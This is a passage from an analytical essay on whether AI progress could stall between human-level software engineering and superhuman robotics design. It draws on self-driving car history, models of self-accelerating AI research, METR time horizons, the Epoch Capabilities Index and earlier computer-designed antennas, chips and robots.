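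A simple lack of demand also seems unlikely at the far end of the interval. About half of the world's income is pay for work, so a machine that could do most manual jobs cheaply would have an enormous market. Demand is less certain in the middle of the interval. Customers who are happy with the software an AI system writes may not pay much for a better one, just as most listeners were happy with the compact disc, and the abilities needed for robotics design might then need separate funding. Both causes played a part in the airliner levelling off, since further progress was possible but cost more than buyers would pay. AI could stall in a similar way if each step towards robotics design cost many times more than the last while the earnings came only at the end.

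### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the closest precedent for capable software operating in the physical world. In 2007, robot cars drove through mock city traffic in the Urban Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. The results set off a multibillion-dollar race to develop self-driving cars, along with some confident predictions. In 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020.

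In the 2017 essay about Einstein and the mouse, Alexander wrote that his impression was that self-driving cars had "been stalled for a while", better than the worst human drivers but worse than the best, which looked like a plateau within the human range. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* (2023) better explains the delay. Developers discover some problems only gradually, because a car that can't stay in its lane never gets far enough to encounter windblown rubbish, and one that can't handle rubbish never drives enough miles to encounter a fire crew. Nobody seems to have predicted that people would disable the cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. A car operated by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise drove into a construction area and stopped in wet concrete.

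Rare failures also take a long time to measure. If fatal crashes happen at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of driving m miles without one is e^(−λm), which falls to 5% when m is about 3/λ. The United States has about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a company would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that its cars had a lower death rate than average, and further if anybody died. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, began as a Google project in 2009 and announced its first million miles with nobody at the wheel 14 years later (Waymo, 2023). TechRadar's *Waymo pulls robotaxis from US highways* puts the total in November 2026 at 271.3 million.

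Most companies didn't last that long. Cruise launched a commercial service in San Francisco in 2022. Fortune (2024) reports that the company took its cars off the streets the next year after its handling of an accident. General Motors stopped paying for Cruise's robotaxi work at the end of 2024. If Alphabet had given up too, driverless taxis in America might now look like a technology that had reached its limit.

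Instead, Waymo's service has grown quickly. UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* reports that paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026. In its own analysis of the 220 million miles its cars had driven by March 2026, Waymo (2026) found 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers had in the same areas. Quartz (2026) notes that the research behind these figures has passed peer review, but that the cars drive only on city roads mapped in advance and that the worst crashes are too rare to support firm conclusions. Even with those reservations, the cars have improved a great deal since 2017, so the apparent plateau was a temporary slowdown.

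Driverless cars still have rare failures. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on a freeway near San Francisco, and the next day another tried to pass police who were deliberately holding back traffic. Three years earlier, Second Thoughts had included both construction and police directing traffic in its list of hard cases. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November and that Waymo then withdrew them from freeways everywhere. It was the second such pause of the year. Waymo has also recalled more than 3,000 cars because their software led some of them to drive into standing water, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco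 quoted in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), thinks the cars are safer than human drivers but often fail to understand context.

Waymo's cars still need some human help. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that remote staff helped a stopped car 4.9 times per 1,000 miles in the third quarter, a rate that had not improved since the previous quarter. Collisions, including even the lightest contact, fell from 291 to 201, although the cars drove 18% further. Nearly half of the miles had no passenger aboard. Hubbard suggests several possible reasons, including that Waymo added cars faster than demand for rides grew.

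Driverless cars work, and Waymo's figures suggest they are safer than human drivers, but nineteen years after the Urban Challenge they still do very little of the driving. Waymo's fleet is about 4,000 cars, according to UA.News' *Waymo aims for 20,000 robotaxis by end of 2027*. Americans drive roughly 3.2 trillion miles a year, and all the driverless miles Waymo has ever recorded come to less than 0.01% of that. Some of those nineteen years went into improving the software, and the rest into approvals, mapping, depots and building cars.

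Self-driving is a better precedent for the use of robots than for their design. A self-driving system operates a car that people designed, and it does so on public roads, where a mistake can kill someone. An AI system that designs a robot hand can make its mistakes in a workshop, and a factory can put the first hands behind a fence, where a failure would only mean a dropped part. A design tool also doesn't need a regulator's permission for every town. For these reasons, robotics design could improve much faster than self-driving did. But the designer has to anticipate the odd situations its robots will meet, and it can learn about many of them only from robots already at work. A home robot would meet as many surprises as a car does, and its designer would probably discover them just as slowly.

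## Models of AI research that speeds itself up

An AI system that does software engineering can help build its own successor. This loop is the main reason to expect AI to get from human-level software engineering to superhuman robotics design, perhaps quickly. Chess programs had no such loop because people designed each new one, so progress went at the pace of human research.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that if an AI could do a researcher's whole job, OpenAI could run enough copies to match about 20 million full-time researchers, give or take a factor of ten. The leading companies employ thousands. The paper's co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. The estimate divides the roughly 10 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) that OpenAI's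 chips can generate in a day by the roughly 500,000 that a model generates on a research task that fills a working day. It assumes that a system as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models, which may not be true at first.

Such a large workforce would probably speed up research immediately. Whether progress would then keep accelerating depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how quickly the workforce grows.

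### The standard model

Most analyses start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones devised in 1995 for technology in general:

dA/dt = c · A^(1−b) · R^k

Here A is software efficiency, which doubles when the same chips can do twice as much AI work, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. R is research input, the amount of research going on at the time, and c is a constant. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software efficiency:

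growth rate = c · A^(−b) · R^k

The number b describes how fast ideas get harder to find. If b is 1 and research input stays the same, the growth rate halves each time A doubles. The number k describes how much extra researchers add to progress. If k is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles progress. If k is lower, doubling them adds less than that, because some of them duplicate each other's work.

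Now suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to A. Putting A in place of R, and letting c absorb the extra constant, gives:

growth rate = c · A^(k−b)

Researchers call the ratio r = k/b the returns to research. If r is above 1, the growth rate rises as software improves, which leads to a software intelligence explosion, meaning accelerating progress on a fixed stock of chips. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. People can estimate r from past data because it is also the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles.

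Suppose b is 1. At r = 0.7, the growth rate varies as A^(−0.3), so a tenfold gain in software efficiency multiplies it by 10^(−0.3), which roughly halves it. At r = 1.2, the same gain multiplies the growth rate by 10^0.2, an increase of about 58%.

The table extends this example. Its assumption that the first doubling after full automation takes a month comes from Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In the last row, better software adds nothing to research input, so R never grows.

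| | Tenfold gain | Thousandfold gain | 100,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1.2 | 2.9 months | 5.8 months | 7 months |
| r = 1 | 3.3 months | 10 months | 17 months |
| r = 0.7 | 4.3 months | 2.5 years | 11 years |
| R never grows | 9 months | 83 years | 8,300 years |

For comparison, effective compute grew 100,000-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-4, by MacAskill and Moorhouse's lower estimate. That growth took four years, and much of it came from more chips.

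At r = 0.7, progress slows but never stops. An r below 1 is therefore a reason to expect a slowdown inside the interval, but not by itself a reason to expect a plateau. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that diminishing returns alone can't halt progress in the standard model, but he adds that this result comes from the equation's simple form. Slightly different equations do level off. The model also doesn't specify where physical limits lie. Near such a limit, r would have to fall towards zero, however high it had been.

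Forethought's example sets k to 1, whereas the table sets b to 1. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last in Forethought's example, compared with 23% in the table, and software still becomes about 30 times as efficient in the first year. So even a weakening feedback loop could produce a year of very fast progress.

### Estimates of r

To estimate r, researchers compare how fast software improved in a field with how fast research effort grew. Forethought collects several estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. For image recognition between 2012 and 2022, the central estimate is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for finding the best plan under constraints), 1.6 for learning to play video games from less data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

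Forethought's best guess for AI software as a whole is between 1 and 4, because the estimates leave out gains such as better tools and better training after the main run. It lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with a fixed supply of chips, since past researchers got more computing power for experiments every year, and some of the progress credited to them may have come from that added computing power.

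Chess programs surpassed the best human players despite an r of 0.8, because programmers had ever faster computers. An r below 1 therefore doesn't rule out superhuman performance if inputs keep growing. The low r would only have mattered for chess if the programs had needed to improve themselves on the computers of 1980.

Chan and colleagues use newer estimates of r by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, with central values from 1.2 to 1.9 across three fields of AI research. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values below 1. If r stayed at the central values and nothing else got in the way, Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. Software efficiency would first double in 4.5 months, and each later doubling would take 76% as long as the one before.

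That calculation uses an average k of 1.40 and an average b of 1.01. A k of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by about 2.6, which is odd, because larger teams usually duplicate more work. Ord, who sets out the same equation, takes k to be at most 1. The most likely explanation is that computing power grew along with the number of researchers, and the estimate attributes the effects of both to the researchers. Reducing k to 1 without changing b would make r 0.99. This shows how much the result depends on separating the effect of researchers from that of computing power. It doesn't show that r is below 1, because a proper new estimate would change b as well.

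The estimates also err in the other direction, because they mostly ignore improvements made after the main training run and the possibility that one brilliant system may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones. The data on research effort are crude too, since Ho and Whitfill count the people who published papers in a field. They say in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the debate rests on shakier data than most people realise. A reasonable guess is that r is a little above 1 if computing power keeps growing. If the stock of chips stays fixed, r is about as likely to be below 1 as above it.

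### How much AI research AI already does

These estimates describe a company in which AI does all the research. Today people still direct the work and do a good deal of it, so the loop is weaker than the standard model implies. Several measures from AI companies suggest that the human share is shrinking fast:

- At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026.
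- Anthropic also says that AI completed 26% of its research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from about 1% early in the year.
- Anthropic compared its models with its researchers at choosing what to do next in a research project. Its 2025 models made the better choice half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.
- OpenAI says that the share of its research computing power that it uses to run coding agents grew 100-fold in six months.
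- Anthropic staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive.

All these figures come from companies that sell AI, and each has a weakness. Code is easy to count, but deciding which program to write may matter more than writing it. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work AI had led. A 100-fold increase may start from almost nothing. People are also poor judges of their own speed. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took longer when they used AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. METR's 2026 survey of technical workers produced estimates of 1.4 to 2 times, well below the figure from Anthropic's staff.

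Even an accurate estimate of how much AI speeds up one person's work would overstate how much it speeds up research as a whole, because a programmer who finishes the code in a quarter of the time still has to wait for the experiment to run. AI may also be making the easy gains first. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare a research agent to a robot that helps to pick apples but reaches only the low branches. If that is right, today's rapid gains will shrink once the easy improvements run out, unless new models can make harder ones. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced OpenAI researchers can finish in hours or days.

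### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use figures like these to test whether AI progress would now accelerate without more people or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into a single score. They multiply three numbers, and progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is more than 1.

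1. Returns to research. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, while research inputs have also grown about threefold, so r is about 1.
2. The effect of efficiency on capability. The index rises by about 6.5 points when efficiency grows by a factor of 2.7 (the mathematical constant e).
3. The effect of capability on research. This is the proportion by which research productivity rises for each extra point on the index, and nobody has measured it properly.

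The product exceeds 1 if the third number is more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Since early 2025 the index has risen by about 16 points. If researchers are now four times as productive as they were then, each point has raised their productivity by about 9%, because 1.09^16 is about 4. This is less than 15%, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop doesn't yet sustain itself. They expect the effect per point to be rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

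The conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year when all parts of training are counted. If only that input changed, r would be about 2.1, the threshold would drop to 7%, and the loop would already pass the test. But if researchers are only twice as productive as in early 2025, each point has added about 4%, which is below both thresholds. The second correction seems at least as justified as the first, so the best reading is that the loop does not yet pass, though this is not certain. In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), two of the authors call their numbers "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

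### Thorstad's objection and the cost of experiments

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that ideas usually get harder to find, so AI systems that improve themselves should make smaller and smaller gains. Good evidence supports the premise. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found that keeping computer chip density doubling at its regular pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

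The standard model already includes this effect, as the number b. Whether progress accelerates depends on whether each gain in efficiency adds researchers faster than it makes the next gain harder. For computer hardware, Forethought cites estimates of r of about 5 to 7, which may be somewhat too high. Each doubling of cumulative research spending brought several doublings in performance per dollar, even though each doubling in performance needed more people than the last. If faster chips had supplied the extra engineers, chip progress would have accelerated. So Thorstad's evidence shows that b is above zero but doesn't settle whether r is below 1. His argument would be stronger if returns fell steeply above the level of today's systems, but nobody has data from that range.

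A shortage of computing power for experiments is a more serious obstacle. AI researchers find out whether an idea works by training models with it, and a million extra researchers don't add any chips. Economists often describe two inputs that need each other with a formula such as this one:

R = (½·L^ρ + ½·K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

L is the amount of thinking researchers do, K is the computing power for experiments, and both equal 1 today. A negative ρ means that neither can easily replace the other. If ρ is −0.2 and L grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to zero and R approaches (½)^(−5), which is 32. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives a similar limit, with an unlimited supply of perfect AI researchers making software progress at most about 30 times faster.

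Whether progress plateaus depends more on what happens after R reaches its limit, when research input stays fixed, as in the last row of the table. Suppose software efficiency now doubles every six months, b is 1, and research becomes 32 times faster overnight. A tenfold gain in efficiency would take less than two months and a thousandfold gain about 16 years, but a 100,000-fold gain would take more than 1,500 years. AI would improve quickly at first, then almost stop improving. Whether it could design superhuman robots by then depends on how much better the software would have to be, which nobody knows.

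Forethought replies that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If a new algorithm can train a small model with a tenth of the computing power, the same chips can run ten times as many experiments of that size, so K effectively grows. Researchers may also learn enough from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its training computation.

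This reply fails if useful experiments must be nearly as large as the biggest models. When algorithms improve, developers train bigger models, and the experiments grow with them. The limited evidence is divided. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how well researchers and computing power can replace each other in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, but Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive. Chan and colleagues report that, on these data, a software intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Josephson found in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the algorithms that help large models most also take the most computing power to find and test.

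Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the loop produces a true plateau. Suppose that T is training computation, A is the quality of the algorithms, and capability equals T multiplied by whichever of A and T is smaller. Better algorithms then help only until A reaches T. If the supply of chips stopped growing at that point, capability would stay at T² however much the algorithms improved. Past algorithms seem to have helped large models more than small ones, which is consistent with this formula. But researchers may have found such algorithms because every company planned to train larger models, so that was the kind they looked for. If chips became scarce, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work well on a fixed number of chips.

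Training also takes time. The longest runs last three months or more, and a new model can't help with research until it is trained. Ord calls the length of each round of the loop the generation time, and he thinks it very unlikely to fall close to zero. He considers it plausible that progress would speed up as AI took over from people, hold at a fast but steady rate once the generation time could shrink no further, and level off much later. Developers could use efficiency gains to shorten training. In Forethought's example, a company with a 30-fold gain in training efficiency could finish an effectively ten times larger run in a third of the time. Slow training therefore limits how fast AI could get from human-level software engineering to superhuman robotics design, but it gives no reason to expect a stall in between.

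### Halperin's model and Erdil's objection

Assuming a fixed number of chips helps test whether software alone is enough, but companies would keep buying chips. The economist Basil Halperin, with Tom Davidson and two others, has built a model in which AI improves both software and hardware. Cunningham and colleagues, who use a version of the model, say it also includes a loop in which more capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable.

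Loops that are too weak on their own can sustain an acceleration together. Suppose the software loop has a strength of 0.7, where anything above 1 would sustain itself, and that extra chips and data for training add 0.2 and extra chips for research add another 0.2. The total is 1.1, so progress accelerates, even though it would have slowed down with the software loop alone. In the full model, each kind of progress can speed up all the others, and progress accelerates if the largest eigenvalue of a matrix of these effects, which measures their combined strength, is more than 1. Chan and colleagues report that in this model, fast enough automation of software and hardware research could set off an explosion even if some tasks remained hard to automate.

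In Halperin's model, a low r for software matters less as long as the other loops can run. Those loops are slower, because a chip factory takes years to build while a better algorithm can be used the week it is found, and they depend on a growing supply of chips. An r of 0.7 for software would then mean slower progress until the factories were ready.

Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, doubts that AI research would be automated so far ahead of other work. In *Most AI Value Will Come from Broad Automation, Not from R&D* (2025), he and Matthew Barnett argue that a research job takes many abilities besides reasoning, such as working with colleagues and keeping a long project on course. They conclude that by the time AI could do the whole job, it could also do most other jobs.

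Chan and colleagues give reasons to expect the opposite order. AI research happens almost entirely on computers and has many clear measures of success, and AI companies know their own work better than they know anyone else's. Events in 2026 partly support this view, since AI now writes most of the code at Anthropic while most other occupations have changed much less. But code can be tested more quickly than other parts of research, and Erdil could still be right about those parts, such as deciding which expensive experiment should get the chips.

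If Erdil is right, AI would take longer to get from human-level software engineering to superhuman robotics design, but a stall between the two would not be much more likely. AI would spread through many occupations before it took over its own research, and the income would pay for chips and data. A system broad enough to replace a research team would also be closer to robotics design than one that only writes excellent code.

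### Whether the gains would reach robotics design

Even a software intelligence explosion might not improve the abilities needed for robotics design. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which produce value in the rest of the economy. The self-improvement loop needs only the narrow ones. AI could get better at making training cheaper, and use that skill to make training cheaper still, while hardly improving at gearbox design. They think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term, with fast progress in software, mathematics and other tasks that a computer can check.

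Ord similarly suggests that performance on skills that are hard to check automatically may level off even with unlimited effective compute. If so, progress on some parts of robotics design would plateau between human-level software engineering and superhuman robotics design, and this could happen at any value of r.

The need to build and test prototypes also limits how much AI can speed up robotics design. Suppose a team designing a robot hand spends half its time on drawings, calculations and software, and the other half on building prototypes and testing them until they wear out. If AI does the desk work a thousand times faster, the project still takes just over half as long as before. The saving could be larger if the AI's designs needed fewer prototypes, but only if it became better at predicting how real parts fail. Cunningham and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to AI research itself,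 where progress on one kind of algorithm can cause a burst of faster progress that ends when another kind becomes the limit.

Faster AI research could help with the lack of robotics data. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system, while trying to raise its test scores, might discover algorithms that learn from far fewer examples and keep learning after release. These would suit robotics well, because a prototype that takes a month to break provides only one example of a failure a month. Cotra's forecast that AI will soon learn physical skills from much less data depends on a discovery of this kind. Research that only made today's training methods cheaper would help much less, because the data on worn gears and torn cables would still be missing.

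The existing estimates can't be used to determine whether AI progress would stall between human-level software engineering and superhuman robotics design. The figure of 6.5 points for the effect of efficiency on capability comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines tests that models take on a computer. Nobody has published a similar figure for designing physical machines.

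## Measured progress in software and in physical engineering design

A stall on the way to superhuman robotics design might first appear in the measures that researchers update most often. METR's time horizons cover software tasks, and the Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many kinds of tests. Both were still rising fast in 2026. Neither measures the design of physical machines, so assessing progress in robotics design requires separate evidence.

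### METR's time horizons

METR introduced time horizons in March 2025. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and their co-authors (2025) estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading model, had a horizon of around 50 minutes. They found that the longest horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. The curve has this form:

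chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and h is the 50% horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is one half. A larger β makes the chance of success fall more steeply as tasks get longer. The curve averages over very uneven results. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but it succeeded every time on a third of the tasks of roughly that length, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

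The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar for anyone who needs reliable work. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026, reached a time horizon of about 16 hours at 50% success. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives about 4 hours at 80%. Those two figures fit a curve on which the odds of success halve each time task length doubles (a β of 1). On that curve, the model would succeed 95% of the time on tasks of about 50 minutes, and 99% of the time only on tasks of less than 10 minutes. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, but its 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends. Marcus is right that the 50% horizon overstates what the models do reliably, but this doesn't mean that growth has slowed.

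Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's estimates for several leading models. The last column follows from them.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Average doubling time since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3 months |

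The last row is very uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. At 5 hours, the doubling time since GPT-5 would be about eight months, a slower pace than the long-run trend, and at 66 hours it would be about six weeks. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical accident.

METR estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This requires tasks that the model usually fails, and METR is running out of them. The enlarged set that METR (2026) released in January has 228 tasks. Only 31 take a person eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for just five of those. METR therefore calls estimates above 16 hours unreliable. In that range, the estimates can show that a model is better than the last one but not how much better.

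The human times contain errors too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis allowing for them. Individual horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The trend could still be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best programmers. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short, and true growth would be faster than the chart shows.

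A tenfold increase in the horizon is also harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* finds that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks, but that difficulty climbs steadily beyond 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The leading models covered most of the easier range between the releases of GPT-4 and o1. Their horizons have kept growing at the same pace since then, even though each increase is now harder to achieve, which is the opposite of what a slowdown would look like.

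*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and forecasts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It links the fast growth to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts. Companies could multiply their spending on this quickly while it was a small part of their budgets, but they could not keep doing so after it became a large part.

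METR's latest results don't clearly show a return to slower growth. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements on 20 November with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. The forecast of slower growth covers another year, so it could still prove correct.

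### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* compares AI systems that have taken different tests. It uses a statistical model to estimate the difficulty of each test and the ability of each system, by finding the values that best fit all the scores. The index can therefore keep rising after systems have mastered the older tests, as long as harder ones replace them.

Epoch originally fixed the ECI scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, 130 points and GPT-5 150. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, above the level projected from the earlier trend for reasoning models. The best score rose by about 18 points a year between the first two models and about 19 points a year after that, so these figures do not appear to show a slowdown. The comparison is only approximate,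 because Epoch has since adopted a new statistical method. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) presents this method as a better guide to the uncertainty in the scores.

Anthropic keeps a similar index for its own models. Infobae reports that METR found the index rising 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to the use of AI in research, though it calls that share very uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It also warns that the index measures tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

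Naam instead attributes much of the same acceleration to Anthropic catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that rising spending and other inputs explain a large part of it. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), one sceptic complains that METR's redacted report "is missing too much", and Cotra agrees that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

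METR also looked for major obstacles that might stop progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months and saw none in algorithms, computing power or data. That is evidence against a plateau in 2027, but METR's understanding of the obstacles changed several times during the visit, and it has little confidence in the conclusion.

### Tasks and whole projects

Good scores on software tasks don't establish that AI has reached human-level software engineering. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a computer can grade. The people whose times METR records also start each task without background knowledge. A two-hour task is therefore one that would take a new hire two hours, and someone who already knew the code might need much less.

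Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that these differences make the chart almost worthless as a guide to real jobs. He relies partly on METR's own account of the differences, which is that the tasks involve no other people or agents, seldom require anyone to economise on a scarce resource, and seldom penalise a single mistake. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when reviewers judge the work as a whole than when automatic tests grade it. Code can pass such tests even if no colleague would want to maintain it.

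Witkin goes too far, because a measure can give the wrong level for an ability and still track its growth. But a whole project does differ greatly from a clean task. Steve Newman, a software engineer who co-founded the company behind Google Docs, illustrates the difference with two of his own projects in Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*.

The first was Writely, which became Google Docs. Newman and two friends built an early version in about four months, or one person-year of work. Parts of it were hard, such as letting several people edit a document at once, but all three could understand the whole system, and they fixed problems as they arose. The second was Scalyr, a system for searching the records that complex web applications produce, which took dozens of engineers ten years, or roughly 100 person-years. With thousands of servers, fixing problems one at a time would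 have been hopeless, so engineers had to review a month of failures and find one change that would prevent a class of them. When the largest customer left, the company spent months deciding what its real advantage was and then several years rebuilding around it.

Newman says the skills that were enough for Writely would often have got in the way at Scalyr. An engineer also learns something about the rest of a large project from working on each piece, and an agent that forgets everything at the end of its task loses that knowledge. He concludes that AI will not have automated software engineering until it can lead projects of 100 person-years.

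In late 2025, when the best time horizon was about two hours, Newman estimated that reaching 100 person-years would take 16 doublings, or until the start of 2035 at seven months each. A person-year is about 2,000 hours, so starting from Claude Mythos Preview's 16 hours, it would take between 13 and 14 more doublings. Horizons would then reach 100 person-years around the end of 2030 if they double every four months, or in 2034 if they double every seven. At the faster pace, they would reach the size of a Writely project in the second half of 2028. All these dates assume only a 50% chance of success, and Newman thinks reliable work might take a few years more.

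An AI researcher who read the essay replied that most projects in his field last three or four months and are easier to split up than large software systems. If so, AI could automate much of its own research before it could handle a project like Scalyr. Another reader said that AI already typed more than 90% of his code, but he worked no faster because typing code had always been a small part of the job.

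### Success on real work at AI companies

Measuring how agents perform on a company's own work avoids some of the problems with artificial tasks. OpenAI found that its agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users. The lowest rate was for a software engineering task, although software engineering is supposed to be AI's strongest skill.

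Naam uses data of this kind to argue that benchmark charts mislead. He estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for unclear requests and broken tools. Estimates derived from Epoch's index and METR's horizons are 41 and 33 times longer. METR had expected some gap, because an expert in a particular field may work up to ten times faster than its testers, but it expected a smaller one. Naam adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart imply.

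OpenAI's published success rates imply faster growth in the length of tasks AI can complete if the threshold is 50% success rather than 80%. From March to October, the success rate doubled for tasks of two to four hours and nearly tripled, from 13%, for tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve to each month's two rates, and treating the tasks as lasting 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives a rough estimate of the time horizons. The 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes to about 2 hours and 13 minutes, doubling every five months, while the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16.

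Two points are a weak basis for a curve, and the 80% figures lie far outside the data. But the pattern is plausible. Agents became much better at finishing long tasks while still failing some short ones, perhaps because the request was ambiguous or the agent lacked a fact everyone on the team knew. Researchers who trust their agents more may also give them harder work, in which case the success rates understate the improvement.

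On this evidence, AI has not yet reached human-level software engineering, so if progress stopped today, it would stop just short of that level rather than between it and superhuman robotics design.

### AI in physical engineering design

Computer programs have designed working physical objects for decades, usually after people reduced the problem to a narrow search with a clear score. In 2006, NASA flew small satellites with an antenna that looked like a bent paper clip. An evolutionary program produced the shape by generating many antennas, keeping those that performed best in simulation, and varying them again. Engineers built and tested the result before launch.

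Chip layout is a more demanding case. In 2021, Google researchers described in *Nature* a system that learned to place the large blocks of a computer chip and finished a layout in under six hours. They reported that its layouts matched or beat those of Google's engineers on power use, speed and area, and Google used the method for its own AI chips. Andrew Kahng of the University of California, San Diego, and his colleagues later tried to reproduce the work and found that conventional methods often did better. The Google researchers replied that Kahng's team had not first trained the system on earlier chips. Even if Google's claims are right, they show progress only in layout, because people had already decided what the chip should do and which blocks it needed.

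Programs have designed robot bodies as well. Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack reported in 2000 that an evolutionary program had designed simple crawling machines together with their control systems. A 3D printer made the bodies, and people only had to fit the motors. In 2023, David Matthews, Sam Kriegman and colleagues described a program that took less than a minute on a personal computer to reshape a simulated block of soft material so that it could walk. They cast the design in silicone rubber, and it walked when they pumped air in and out. But the robot only had to walk, so its designers needed only one score, and they didn't have to design hands or gears or consider its price.

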